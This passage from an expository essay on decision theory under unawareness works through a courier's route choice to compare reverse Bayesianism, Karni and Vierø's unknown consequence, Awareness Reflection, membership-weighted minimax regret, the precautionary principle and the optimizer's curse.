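Augustus De Morgan proposed a special case of the rule in 1838, with α at 0 and θ at 1, which makes the chance of a new kind 1/(T + 1). Warren Ewens's 1972 model in population genetics keeps α at 0 but allows any positive θ. Statisticians studied the same question as the *discovery of species* problem, in which a collector wants to know whether the next specimen will belong to a species she has not yet found. Jim Pitman and Sandy Zabell developed the two-parameter version in the 1990s. Schipper adds a derivation from an agent's choices, so that α and θ describe her beliefs and an observer can calculate them from the values she places on two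 bets.

The courier wants to know what to believe, so she can instead check different values against her log. She has met ten kinds of event in 200 deliveries, counting "nothing unusual" as one. Each row below uses θ = 1.

| α | Kinds she should have expected in 200 deliveries | Chance that the next is of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (De Morgan) | 5.9 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 10.7 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 3.0% |

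An α of 0.2 fits the number of kinds best and gives half the Good–Turing estimate. Schipper's formula uses the number of kinds, whereas the Good–Turing estimate depends on how many of them occurred once. If each of the six rare interruptions had happened twice, in place of six uneventful days, the formula would still give 1.5 per cent, but the Good–Turing estimate would be zero. From her log, the courier can conclude only that the chance is probably a few per cent at most.

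Every rule of this form satisfies reverse Bayesianism. Whatever new kind occurs, the courier's odds of a flood against a rockfall remain 19.8 to 13.8. The rule also gives a probability that reverse Bayesianism does not determine. After a new kind occurs once, the chance of meeting it again on the next delivery is (1 − 0.2)/202, or about 0.4 per cent. This would be a reasonable starting point if the courier came across the residue on a distant road and wondered whether she would meet it again tomorrow. It does not help with today's choice, because the residue is already in front of her.

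### When the record comes from somewhere else

Schipper's first property makes sense only if the agent samples in much the same way each time. Suppose 198 of the courier's deliveries were in the lowlands and only two, both uneventful, were in the mountains. If she counts all 200, the chance of something new is 1.5 per cent. If she counts only the mountain trips, T is 2 and *k* is 1, and the same α and θ give (0.2 + 1)/3, or 40 per cent. That figure is too high for her purpose, because a flood would count as new to the mountains even though she has long known about floods. The formula doesn't determine which record she should use. It is no use for a first trip, because with no observations it gives a new kind a probability of 1.

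She also could not have logged an unforeseen accident that killed her, so her log probably understates the chance of the surprises that matter most.

An agent in a new environment can still consider how often new environments have surprised her. Steele and Stefánsson think that people learn by experience which situations tend to reveal gaps in their awareness, such as unprecedented actions and unusually complex decisions. Their main example is solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions do something similar, but nobody has tried it on the scale that climate change would require, so the available evidence is the long history of other new technologies that had effects nobody foresaw.

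The courier might likewise count only her first trips on unfamiliar routes. If three out of twelve brought something she had never considered, she could put the chance of this happening on the next new route at about a quarter. She would still be assuming that the future resembles the past, but here that means the next new route will be like the earlier ones. Twelve trips are a small sample, and if the next route is a mountain pass, she has to judge whether it is similar enough to the coast roads and forest tracks she has already travelled.

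### Grant and Quiggin's inductive argument

The courier would have no reason to make any of these estimates if she thought her list was complete. *Inductive reasoning about unawareness* (Grant and Quiggin, 2013) states that in the standard logical treatments of belief and awareness, a player in a game cannot believe that there are propositions he is unaware of. It argues that a person whose reasoning is limited can still find inductive support for the possibility that such propositions exist, in her own past and in the limited awareness of other people.

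The courier has often discovered hazards that her earlier lists left out, although each list seemed complete when she made it. She has also watched colleagues set off without considering things that were obvious to her, and they didn't notice that they had missed anything either. So even if today's list seems complete, that is weak evidence that it is.

This argument supports the claim that she is missing something, but it does not show how likely another surprise is. Six surprises would support the claim whether they came in 20 deliveries or in 2,000. To estimate a rate, she needs to know the number of deliveries and to assume that they are comparable. Neither the rate nor the argument indicates how bad the next surprise will be. Grant and Quiggin therefore rely on rules of thumb as well as calculation, and in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2013) they interpret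 the precautionary principle as one of these rules.

A later theory of theirs, from 2015, shows how someone could choose without such a probability. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) describes an agent who first sorts her acts into those open to favourable surprises, those open to none and those open to unfavourable ones. She ranks every act in an earlier group above every act in a later one, and uses probabilities and ordinary utilities only to rank acts within a group. If the courier thinks the pass could bring a nasty surprise and the road could not, she takes the road even if a quick delivery is worth 1,000. This is hard to accept when the chance of a surprise is a fraction of a per cent, but without a probability she cannot object that the chance is so small.

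### Choices that reveal a probability and a utility

Karni and Vierø's own theory, published in its final form in 2017, does assign a probability to discovery. They add one abstract consequence, *x*, to the agent's list. It means "none of the above" and may cover one unknown consequence, many or none. With *x* as a fourth consequence, the courier again has 16 conceivable states. She can fully describe nine of them. In the other seven, at least one of her acts leads to *x*.

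Karni and Vierø want to infer beliefs from choices, so they allow only bets that somebody could settle. A bet can promise the courier "a consequence you have never thought of" in a state where something new turns up, because she can then be given whatever it is. In a state where both routes turn out in familiar ways, there would be nothing to deliver. The bets may therefore pay *x* only in the seven states that already contain it.

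For these bets they assume the usual axioms of expected utility and a *separability* axiom. Separability requires that her ranking of prizes for the seven incompletely described states does not depend on what she would receive in the other nine. They prove that she then has a unique probability for each state and a utility for *x*, so that the value of an act is

Σ over known consequences *c* of P(act yields *c*) × u(c) + P(act yields *x*) × u(x).

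Two comparisons reveal the new numbers. In the first, the courier compares a bet that wins a prize if neither route brings anything new with a lottery that wins the same prize with a known chance. If she is indifferent when that chance is 0.985, her probability of a discovery is 0.015. In the second, she supposes that something new does turn up and compares having it with a gamble between a quick delivery and a wasted climb. If she is indifferent when the gamble offers a 0.3 chance of the quick delivery, u(x) is 3.

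An observer can also use the theory to detect that someone suspects there are outcomes she hasn't thought of. Karni and Vierø imagine a patient who can take an established medicine or a newly approved one that did better in trials. She would rather bet on the new medicine's success than on the old one's, yet she takes the old one. These choices would conflict if she thought each medicine could only succeed or fail, but they make sense if she also allows for unknown side effects. Suppose success has a utility of 10, failure 0, and an unknown effect u(x). The old medicine succeeds with probability 0.6, while the new one succeeds with probability 0.7 and has an unknown effect with probability 0.1. The old medicine then has an expected utility of 6 and the new one 7 + 0.1·u(x), so she prefers the old one if u(x) is below −10.

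After a discovery, the probability of a further one may fall, stay the same or rise. Karni and Vierø observe that as explorers mapped the Earth, fewer regions remained unknown, but that the discovery of atoms and of the structure of DNA revealed how much more there was to find. Their axioms preserve the ratios between probabilities within the set of states that the agent could already describe and within the set that she could not. The axioms don't determine how much probability should move between the two sets, but Schipper's rule does. With an α of 0.2, one more new kind raises the courier's chance of another from 1.49 to 1.58 per cent, while De Morgan's rule lowers it from 1/201 to 1/202 whatever happens. Neither rule takes account of what was discovered, although a discovery like that of atoms seems to be better evidence of further surprises than the discovery of the last unmapped island.

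### Whether "none of the above" can have a utility

A broken leg and a short cut would both count as *x* for the courier. One may doubt that she has any real preference between this mixture and a quick delivery, since she cannot say what she is comparing. Karni and Vierø accept part of the objection. They think it "too farfetched" to suppose that anyone has preferences about receiving *x* in a state where nothing new happens, and for the same reason they exclude an act that yields *x* for certain. But the doubt also applies to the bets they keep, because the courier has to rank *x* now, even if a discovery is certain to give it a meaning later.

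They interpret u(x) as an attitude to the unknown, such as fear or excitement. This gives the number a meaning, but a poor one for deciding how to act. A gloomy courier would avoid the pass and a cheerful one would cross it, even if both had the same evidence about what surprises on mountains are like.

Steele and Stefánsson give the preference a better basis. They point out that people often reason about loosely described events. A man deciding whether to cycle or drive to work may take into account that "some unusual road incident" could occur, without considering whether it would be a collision or an attack by magpies. He can judge that he would rather be in a car if it happened, and give the event a probability. An entry for unknown contingencies is more abstract, but they think it differs only in degree. A policymaker considering solar radiation management could give its unknown effects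 a negative utility because the unforeseen effects of major technologies have tended to disrupt natural and social systems.

The comparison with the cyclist is imperfect because he could list a dozen incidents if asked, while the courier can't list any. She does, however, have a record of earlier surprises. If the six that happened once had utilities of 8, 6, 5, 3, 0 and −40, their average is −3, and she has some reason to use −3 for *x*. The preference then reflects an expectation about events like those six. But the average is negative only because of the −40, so the figure is fragile. Karni and Vierø's single u(x) also requires her to use the same value for the pass and the road, and the record gives her no reason to do so.

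### Planning over many periods

In Karni and Vierø's theory, the agent's awareness grows once. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the theory to an agent who makes decisions over a finite series of periods and may discover several new consequences at any point. The agent's possible futures form a tree in which each branch records both what has happened and what the agent has become aware of. The tree could become unmanageable, because later discoveries may build on earlier ones that the agent can't yet describe. Vierø therefore adds an axiom under which the agent treats different unknown consequences as one.

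An agent with a complete list can decide in advance what to do at every branch and never have reason to change her mind. The courier can plan to cross the pass every day this week and to take the road if it is blocked, but she cannot plan what to do about the residue. Vierø requires only forward-looking consistency. When the courier discovers the residue on Wednesday, she may drop her plan and still hold that it was right given what she was aware of on Monday.

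Until then, she has to evaluate her future with preferences she does not yet have. Vierø's agent uses a forecast of her own future utility function, made with her present awareness. At time *t* she maximises

u(consumption now) + E[Σ over later periods τ of β^(τ−t) × u(estimated consumption at τ)],

where β is the discount factor and E is her expectation given her current information and awareness. In Vierø's application, an investor holds an asset whose returns may take forms that nobody has yet imagined. Each discovery changes how the investor weighs the present against the future, so asset prices, and expectations about them, fluctuate more than they would with a complete list.

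### Awareness Reflection

If the courier can forecast her own future attitudes, one may ask how they should bear on her present ones. Steele and Stefánsson propose a principle for beliefs that they call *Awareness Reflection*. It applies when an agent predicts that, between now and some later time, she will gain awareness and nothing else will change. Her present probability for any proposition A should then equal the probability she expects to have at that time. In its formal version,

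P(A | her more aware probabilities are P⁺) = P⁺(A).

If a person has a complete list of the probabilities she might later give an event, the principle requires her present probability to be their average, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For example, a courier who now gives a probability of 0.8 that a pass is open might think there is a 2/3 chance that she will raise it to 0.9 once she knows the pass better, and a 1/3 chance that she will lower it to 0.6. The weighted average is 0.8, so she satisfies the principle.

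Even so, she is certain that her 4 to 1 ratio will change to either 9 to 1 or 3 to 2. Awareness Reflection permits such a change, which reverse Bayesianism forbids when taken as a rule for planning. Anyone who plans to keep her ratios automatically satisfies Awareness Reflection, because an agent who anticipates a discovery already has an entry that covers it, and the discovery only refines that entry.

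The informal argument for the principle is that people should defer to a more aware version of themselves. If the courier expects that tomorrow she will be just as rational and well informed, will have thought of more possibilities, and will be less confident that the pass is open, she has no good reason to stay more confident today.

### The Dutch book argument, premise by premise

Steele and Stefánsson support the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose. Suppose the courier thinks there is a 0.5 chance that she will give "open" a probability of 0.6 when she is more aware. Call this event L. Her present probability for "open", given L, is 0.8, but the principle requires it to be 0.6. A bookmaker sells her three bets.

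| Bet | Price | What it pays her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 if L happens and the pass is open |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 if L does not happen |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 if L happens |

Each price equals the bet's expected value by her own probabilities, and she pays 0.9 in all. If L does not happen, she collects 0.8 and has lost 0.1. If L happens, she collects 0.2 from bet 3, and the bookmaker offers her 0.6 for a promise to pay him 1 if the pass is open. She accepts because she now considers that price fair. If the pass is open, she wins 1 on bet 1 and pays it to the bookmaker. If it is blocked, she wins nothing on bet 1 and owes him nothing. Either way she has received 0.8 after paying 0.9, so she has again lost 0.1.

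The argument depends on her accepting every bet whose price equals its expected value. Bordley's suspicious bettor would refuse, and this objection is especially strong here because the principle applies only to someone who expects to discover something she has not considered. The bets still reveal a mismatch in her attitudes, because she values a claim on "open", given L, at 0.8 but knows she would sell it for 0.6 if L happened.

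Another premise is that being open to a guaranteed loss is a sign of irrational beliefs. Steele and Stefánsson claim only that this Dutch book argument may be valid if such arguments are valid elsewhere, and they do not defend the premise in general.

The courier must also be certain that nothing but her awareness will change. If she expects altitude sickness to make her gloomy and so lower her probability tomorrow, that is no reason to lower it today. Steele and Stefánsson call such disturbances *epistemic interferences*, a term that also covers experiences so transformative that they change a person's whole system of beliefs. The principle excludes these cases by definition, but it may be hard to apply. Steele and Stefánsson also hold that when awareness grows, there is no general way to tell a stable change of belief from an unstable one. The courier has to judge the process that changes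 her mind, for example by considering whether she was thinking clearly at the time.

The most doubtful premise is that P(A | P⁺) exists. For it to exist, the courier must recognise the beliefs she might end up with and give them positive probabilities, but she can't name the discovery that would produce them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she can predict how becoming aware of something new will affect her confidence in things she already recognises without predicting what that new thing will be. This is central to their argument that awareness growth can be anticipated even though its content cannot. L is a statement about a number she will assign to "open", and it contains only ideas she already has.

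The reply shows that such predictions are possible, but few people could list exact probabilities with a chance for each, as the formal principle requires. The courier might learn from her log that surprises on mountain routes have usually made her less confident of getting through, by about 0.1 on average. This is much less information, but it is enough for the informal principle to count against her present probability of 0.8 if she expects such a surprise and has not already allowed for it. Steele and Stefánsson also state a weaker version of the principle, which an agent without the conditional probability cannot violate.

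### The same principle for preferences

Under *Preference Awareness Reflection*, an agent who predicts that she will only gain awareness should not predict that her ranking of two acts will change. Here, predicting a ranking means comparing the expected utilities that she expects, on average, to give the acts later.

The definition matters because a reversal can be likely without violating the principle. Suppose the courier gives crossing its old score of 8 and the road 6. She thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a discovery will lower crossing's score to 5 and a 0.4 chance that it will raise it to 12.5. She will probably come to prefer the road, but crossing still averages 8, so she may rank it first today. If she can wait for the discovery before choosing, she should, because she can then pick whichever option scores higher and expect 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 12.5 = 8.6.

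For preferences, Steele and Stefánsson argue from self-binding rather than a Dutch book. If the courier prefers the pass now but expects, on average, to rank the road higher once she is more aware, she should be willing to pay someone to stop her from turning back, and so pay to act on less information. They contrast her with a father of toddlers who has a vasectomy while he still remembers the sleepless nights, because he expects to want another child later. His choice may be sensible because he is better informed now than he will be once the memory fades, or because his values may change.

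The principle, like London and Mohseni's assumption about averages, requires an agent who expects more hazards than benefits to lower her scores beforehand. She can use a log to estimate by how much. If the courier's log shows that surprises on passes have typically made crossings 3 units worse, and she puts the chance of a surprise at a quarter, she should subtract 0.75 from any score for crossing that ignores them. That lowers the 8 to 7.25, which is still higher than the road's score if the road has no surprises.

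## Choosing when some hazards cannot be described

The courier could subtract 0.75 from the score for crossing because she had a log of earlier surprises on passes. If she had no log but still suspected that her list of states was incomplete, she could add a residual state, "none of the above", to the table she drew up before she saw the residue.

| | Open | Blocked | None of the above |
|---|---|---|---|
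| Cross the pass | 10 | 0 | ? |
| Take the long road | 6 | 6 | ? |

The last column covers rockfalls, short cuts and anything else she has missed, so she cannot tell from it what either act would yield. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, quote the economist Mark Machina's 2003 complaint that such a catch-all has "a very ill-defined consequence".

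To choose between two acts, the courier needs only the difference between the missing entries. Let *d* be the amount by which the road is better than the pass in the residual state. Crossing leads by 2 on the states she can describe. If she gives the residual state a weight of 0.1 and leaves the other weights at 0.8 and 0.2, crossing is better when 0.1*d* is below 2, so *d* must be below 20.

### A distribution or a pair of bounds

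Economists faced the same problem in contract theory. In 1999 Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole proposed that the parties to a contract assign a subjective probability to the residual state and a subjective distribution to their payoffs in it. The courier might give *d* a 0.5 chance of being 0, a 0.3 chance of being 10 and a 0.2 chance of being 50. The average is 13, which is below 20, so she crosses. Oliver Hart and John Moore criticised the proposal the same year and preferred to speak of states that the parties cannot describe, but they also used probabilities.

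This method always gives her an answer, but the answer is sensitive to the chances she assigns. If she changes the chances to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the average rises to 23 and she takes the road. She has no evidence that favours one set of chances over the other, since both concern things she has not thought of.

Dominitz and Manski want a theory for people who cannot form probabilities they believe in. They therefore ask only for bounds on *d*, such as

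0 ≤ d ≤ 50.

The idea comes from Manski's work on public policy, where analysts often assume that two quantities are exactly equal because the data cannot show how far apart they are. He prefers to assume that they differ by no more than a stated amount. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that people can agree widely on conclusions drawn from weak assumptions, while conclusions that need strong ones can be sharply disputed. Giving every act the same utility if something unforeseen happens, the practice Bordley criticised, amounts to setting both bounds at 0.

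The courier still has to find the bounds. The coated pass she is about to discover would fit these bounds, because with *v* at −20 the road is better by 26. But if she were certain to fall in the unforeseen state, with a utility of −120, the road would be better by 126. So if she sets an upper bound of 50, she is already assuming something about hazards she cannot describe.

### Degrees of membership

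Dominitz and Manski also give each state a *degree of membership* in the list, μ, between 0 and 1, whereas the standard theory treats a state as either possible or impossible. They take this notion from the fuzzy set theory that Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965. The residual state has a degree too, which the standard theory implicitly sets at 0.

Dominitz and Manski give an example from monetary policy. Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent modelled the US Federal Reserve as averaging, from 1960 onward, over three theories of the economy. Economists had not yet developed two of these theories in 1960, so Cogley and Sargent gave each a starting probability of only 0.01. Dominitz and Manski think that both theories belonged in the residual state at that time.

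A degree of membership is not meant to be a probability. Suppose the courier does not know the chance that the pass is blocked, and treats each possible chance as a state. She fully accepts 0.1 as a possibility, but half doubts a rumour that the chance is 0.8. Crossing scores 9 if the chance is 0.1 and 2 if it is 0.8, while the road scores 6 in both states. Under ordinary minimax regret she takes the road, because its largest regret is 3 and crossing's is 4. If she gives the rumour a degree of 0.5, she halves the regret in that state. Crossing's largest regret is then 2, less than the road's 3, so she crosses. Dominitz and Manski's medical example has the same form. A doctor chooses between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively, and some possible values for the chance of illness have higher degrees of membership than others.

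Degrees also don't have to add up to 1. The courier can give the residual state a degree of 0.1 without lowering any other degree, whereas giving it a probability of 0.1 would require lowering the combined probability of "open" and "blocked" by 0.1.

### Two criteria, worked on the pass

The first of Dominitz and Manski's criteria picks the act with the highest weighted sum,

Σ over states *s* of μ(s) × u(act in s).

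The second is *membership-weighted minimax regret*. The agent multiplies each act's regret in each state by the state's membership degree, and picks the act whose largest product is smallest. For the residual state, she uses the largest regret her bounds allow.

Suppose the courier gives a weight of 0.8 to "open", 0.2 to "blocked" and 0.1 to the residual state, with *d* between 0 and 50. Over the described states, crossing beats the road by 8 − 6 = 2. The residual state adds 0.1*d* in favour of the road, which is between 0 and 5. Since 2 lies within that range, the weighted sum does not rank the two acts, and she needs another rule for choosing under ambiguity.

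Weighted minimax regret does give an answer:

| | Open | Blocked | Residual | Largest without the residual state | Largest with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the pass | 0 | 1.2 | 5 | 1.2 | 5 |
| Take the long road | 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Without the residual state she crosses, because 1.2 is less than 3.2. With it she takes the road, because 5 is more than 3.2.

The result depends on the residual weight:

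| Weight of the residual state | Weighted sum | Weighted minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Cross | Cross |
| 0.05 | No ranking | Cross |
| 0.1 | No ranking | Road |

Her choice depends as much on the upper bound as on the residual weight, since only their product matters. If she cannot put any limit on how much better the road might be, she takes the road under weighted minimax regret whenever the residual weight is above 0.

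In the weighted sum, degrees behave just like probabilities. Dividing the courier's three weights by their total of 1.1 gives 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11, and doesn't change the result of the comparison. Reverse Bayesianism would give her the same figures for an expansion with a probability of 1/11, as "open" is still four times as likely as "blocked". Dominitz and Manski accept that this criterion is the same as ordinary expected utility whenever the weights have a finite total. Because the weights act as probabilities, she also cannot read them simply as degrees of possibility. If she gave "open" and "blocked" a degree of 1 each, because she regards both as fully possible, the road would win by 12 to 10 even without a residual state.

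She cannot settle on a weight for a new state until she knows which criterion she will use, because the two criteria require different weights when a state is split. Suppose she divides "open" into "open and sunny" and "open and cloudy", a difference that matters to neither act. To keep the weighted sum unchanged, she has to share the 0.8 between them. But if each part gets 0.4, the road's largest weighted regret falls from 3.2 to 1.6, and at a residual weight of 0.05 she switches from the pass to the road. To keep the largest weighted regret unchanged, she has to give each part the full 0.8, which would raise crossing's lead in the weighted sum from 2 to 5.2.

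The courier would also have difficulty responding to new evidence. Dominitz and Manski suggest that an agent who uses the weighted sum could update her weights by Bayes' theorem, but they state the rule for lists without a residual state. To extend it, the courier would have to say how likely the evidence is in a state she cannot describe. For minimax regret, they follow Abraham Wald's approach, in which the agent decides beforehand how to respond to each possible observation and does not revise her weights. The courier could not have included the residue in such a plan.

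### Why they reject weighted maximin

Dominitz and Manski reject the obvious third criterion because it can violate two conditions they think any reasonable criterion should meet. The rejected criterion would multiply each utility by the state's degree and pick the act with the highest minimum.

One is that states with a degree of 0 should make no difference. If the courier considers only "open" and "blocked", the worst product is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 for the road and 0 for crossing, so she takes the road. If she adds "dragons on the pass" with a degree of 0, the worst product is 0 for both acts, so they tie.

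The other is that raising a state's degree should never turn the agent away from an act that is best in that state. This can fail if 10 is added to all the courier's utilities, which does not change her preferences. Crossing is then worth 20 if the pass is open and 10 if it is blocked, and the road is worth 16 either way. With degrees of 0.1 for "open" and 1 for "blocked", the lowest product of degree and utility is 2 for crossing and 1.6 for the road, so she crosses. Raising the degree of "open" to 0.8 changes these products to 10 and 12.8, so she takes the road, even though crossing is the better act when the pass is open.

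This second failure comes from multiplying positive utilities, since a low weight makes a good outcome look like a bad one. Dominitz and Manski illustrate it with negative utilities, but it cannot occur with those, because a higher degree then makes bad outcomes count for more, as it should. Regret avoids the failure because its zero is not arbitrary. The best act in a state always has a regret of 0.

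### What the residual weight means

In a footnote, Dominitz and Manski consider treating each possible pair of payoffs in the residual state as a separate state. The courier would then need a degree for "the road is 10 better", another for "the road is 11 better", and so on. They find this hard to contemplate, but admit that people may also find it hard to give a degree to the single residual state. They plan to ask decision makers for such degrees and see whether they find the idea useful.

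The admission matters because the courier would choose a different route at 0.05 than at 0.1. She could use the estimate from her log, which is a few per cent for new kinds of interruption, and she would then cross. But that estimate is a probability, and if she trusts it, she has less need of a theory for people who lack one. If she does not trust it, she has little basis for choosing between 0.05 and 0.1.

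### The conditional case for precaution

The *precautionary principle* is a rule in environmental policy for such cases, and it does not require a weight. According to a widely quoted statement from the 1998 Wingspread Conference, people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and the proponent of an activity bears the burden of proof. In 2000, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich defended a version of the principle based on the value of waiting for more information, which an ordinary risk analysis should include anyway.

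Grant and Quiggin offer a different defence. Suppose an agent understands the consequences of one act well, while those of another depend heavily on things she has not considered. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks makes the second act look better than it is. A rule against such acts can offset this bias. She applies the rule first, then maximises expected utility over the acts that remain. Their later paper, *A preference model for choice subject to surprise*, derives this two-stage procedure from axioms.

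The strong form of the rule excludes every strategy open to unfavourable surprises when a secure alternative is available. Grant and Quiggin think this is often too cautious, because it can exclude even finding out more. Suppose the courier could walk to a lookout from which she would see any hazard on the pass, but the walk would lower her payoff by 0.5. If she saw a hazard, she would turn back and end up with 5.5, slightly less than if she had taken the road at once, so the strong form excludes the walk.

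Their modified form allows a risky strategy if it includes a fallback that limits the damage. If the courier sees no hazard from the lookout, she crosses and expects 7.5, which is 1.5 more than the road. If she sees a hazard, she loses 0.5. The possible gain is larger than the possible loss, so the modified form allows her to go and look. Grant and Quiggin prove that the modified form does better on average than the strong form whenever the probability of an unfavourable surprise is below 1/2. In the courier's case, it does better whenever that probability is below 3/4. The proof assumes that she discovers the hazard while she can still turn back.

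The burden of proof makes most sense when one party proposes a project and another has to approve it. In Grant and Quiggin's model, a developer keeps the benefits and society bears the damage. If the regulator approves projects without a study, the developer has no reason to pay for one, since it could only lead to a rejection. If the regulator rejects unstudied projects, the developer may find it worth paying for a study to look for hazards that neither party has thought of.

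### Unpleasant surprises may not be enough

Crossing the pass may still be the courier's better choice even if every surprise there is unpleasant. Suppose crossing is 2 better than the road without a surprise and, on average, 40 worse with one. If the chance of a surprise is 0.03, crossing is better on average by 0.97 × 2 − 0.03 × 40 = 0.74. Similarly, under Grant and Quiggin's theorem, the strong form beats ordinary maximising only if the act that looked best is worse, on average, than the secure one. An outside observer who knew all the hazards could check this condition, but the agent can only ask whether similar choices have turned out badly.

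Grant and Quiggin also accept that surprises can be favourable. An agent has to judge from experience which kind to expect, and a count of good and bad surprises is a poor guide. If nine surprises each lose the agent 1 and a tenth gains it 20, most are unfavourable but together they leave the agent 11 better off. The record may also be lopsided, because a regulator sees the unforeseen harms of the projects it approved but never the unforeseen benefits of those it rejected.

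Dominitz and Manski express the principle through their bounds. The lower bound on *d* is at least 0, so the safe act is never worse in an unforeseen state, and the upper bound is fairly large. This was enough for the courier to take the road under weighted minimax regret, but not under the weighted sum, where the road is clearly better only if the lower bound is at least 20. If an unforeseen state could instead favour the pass by up to 60, perhaps because of an unknown short cut, the largest weighted regret would be 6 for the road and 5 for the pass, so she would cross the pass.

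### When the cautious act has hazards too

The same calculation applies if the danger lies on the road. A *d* of −60 could mean a wonderful discovery on the pass or a disaster on the road, and the courier's choice is the same either way. She has treated the road as safe because she knows it better, but she may still have missed something about it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in 2003 that every course of action carries some risk, so a strong version of the principle forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Grant and Quiggin answer that their rule applies only where a secure option exists, and concede that otherwise there may be no choice that satisfies the principle. This restriction keeps the rule from contradicting itself but considerably narrows its use. In their example, the secure option is to reject the project and keep the status quo, so applying the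 rule to a real case requires judging whether the status quo is secure.

Climate policy shows how hard it can be to choose when some hazards cannot be described. Manski and two co-authors had applied minimax regret to six climate models, and Dominitz and Manski say that this was too optimistic if warming may exceed every forecast. They suggest adding a residual state in which each policy does worse than in any of the described states. Adding this state would not by itself change the ranking of policies, because an equal loss under every policy leaves the differences between them unchanged. The residual state favours rapid cuts in emissions only if gradual cuts would do worse in it. In that case, the cautious option is the one that changes the economy most.

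### Solar radiation management

According to Steele and Stefánsson, the Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative admits that most of the possible side effects of cooling the planet with reflective particles are unknown. A policymaker who would rather deploy the technique than abstain in every event she can describe may still abstain if she expects the undescribed effects of deployment to be bad enough. Steele and Stefánsson point out that this is consistent with maximising expected utility, so she does not need a separate precautionary principle to justify it.

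But their table has a question mark in the row for deploying and in the row for abstaining. They also allow that the unknown effects could make deployment much worse or much better than expected. If the policymaker abstains, the planet keeps warming, and warming could bring effects that nobody has described. Early industrialists did not foresee that new methods of manufacturing and transport would change the climate. The history of unforeseen harm from technology is therefore a reason to worry about continued emissions as well as about the particles. Grant and Quiggin's argument supports abstaining only if the policymaker can show that abstaining is much better understood than deploying, or that its worst surprises are milder than those of deploying.

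Some events she has already named also contain unknowns. She may have listed "severe smog" as a result of deployment and be able to picture smog with everything else unchanged, but not smog combined with some other disturbance, which Steele and Stefánsson call a local catch-all. She can find out how much this catch-all matters to her by comparing her preference given smog in general with her preference given smog alone. If every event on her list might divide in a way she has not thought of, she has no fully described case to use for the comparison.

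Under the modified form of the principle, decision-makers would run a small trial that they could stop. The trial's value depends on whether it would reveal the hazards in time, and a trial small enough to abandon easily may be too small to produce the effects that matter.

### The cactus-eating moth

In the 1920s Australia was overrun by prickly pear, a cactus from abroad. Steele and Stefánsson use a simplified version of the episode, in which a conservationist can release a moth that may eat the cactus or keep uprooting the plants by hand. She considers two states, one in which the moth eats the cactus and releasing it solves the problem, and one in which it doesn't and releasing it wastes her resources. She overlooks the possibility that the moth will eat native plants and become a pest itself, as well as other options, such as a chemical that targets the cactus.

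The moth wiped out the cactus. Under the strong form of the principle, she would have kept digging up the cactus, because that method was familiar and releasing an insect could bring nasty surprises. The country would then have missed the benefit. The feared surprise did not occur, but the outcome was not a favourable surprise either, because "the moth eats the cactus" was one of her two states from the start.

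A single success is weak evidence that releasing the moth was a good decision. Steele and Stefánsson note that other prominent releases of this kind in Australia ended badly. Anyone deciding whether to release another insect should consider those outcomes as well as the consequences of doing nothing, which in this case meant letting the cactus continue to cause known harm.

The modified form would have required a fallback, and a moth that has spread across the country is hard to remove. The conservationist could have tested captive moths on native plants first, but only if she had already thought of the danger to those plants, in which case the hazard would not have been unforeseen. A less specific precaution, such as a long trial in an enclosure with many kinds of plant, might have revealed the danger even if she had not thought of it.

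## When it is safe to act on provisional utilities

Unlike the conservationist, who had time for a trial before she released the moth, the courier has to choose a route today. Her value for a coated crossing is a *provisional utility*, a value assigned to a newly recognised outcome before there are good grounds for it. Acting on it could be "safe" in the sense that she would expect to lose little if the value were wrong, that she would cause no irreversible harm, or that nobody could lead her into a sure loss if she changed the value halfway through her plan. A choice can be safe in one of these senses but not another, so each needs its own test.

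### How much a wrong value can lose

Suppose an agent misjudges the expected utility of every act by at most *e*. The act she chooses then falls short of the best one by at most 2*e*. Let *a* be the act she chooses, *b* the act that is really best, S an act's true score and Ŝ her estimate of it. She chose *a*, so Ŝ(a) is at least as high as Ŝ(b), and therefore

S(b) ≤ Ŝ(b) + e ≤ Ŝ(a) + e ≤ S(a) + 2e.

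She can lose the full 2*e*. For example, say *e* is 1, the road is really worth 6 and the crossing is worth 4. If she underrates the road by 1 and overrates the crossing by 1, both appear to be worth 5, and she may well cross and lose 2.

Now let *q* be 0.3, and let the courier set *v* at 5, as Bordley's averaging did. Crossing appears to score 5.6 + 0.24 × 5 = 6.8, which is 0.8 more than the road, so she crosses. If *v* is really −20, crossing scores 5.6 − 4.8 = 0.8, which is 5.2 less than the road. Her estimate for crossing was too high by 6, so the bound allows a loss of 12. The actual loss is much smaller because she judged the road correctly and because crossing's apparent lead of 0.8 offsets part of her error. In general, the loss is at most the sum of the errors in the two scores, minus the apparent lead of the chosen act.

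This gives her a quick check. An error in *v* changes the score by the size of the error times *q*, the probability of a coated pass, which is 0.24 here. With a lead of 0.8, she chooses wrongly only if *v* is more than about 3.3 too high. If *q* were 0.01, an error of 25 would change the score by just 0.25, and she could act on almost any guess at *v*.

The check requires a limit on how wrong *v* can be. If every coated crossing ended in a fall with utility −120, the true score would be −23.2 and the loss 29.2. A courier who has just thought of coatings may find it hard to rule out that possibility.

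### Why the chosen act tends to be overestimated

An agent whose estimates are right on average should still expect the act she chooses to turn out worse than she estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, attribute this to selection. Picking the act with the highest estimate favours acts that are good, but also acts the agent has overestimated. In their example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the agent should expect the option she picks to be worth 0.85 less than she estimated.

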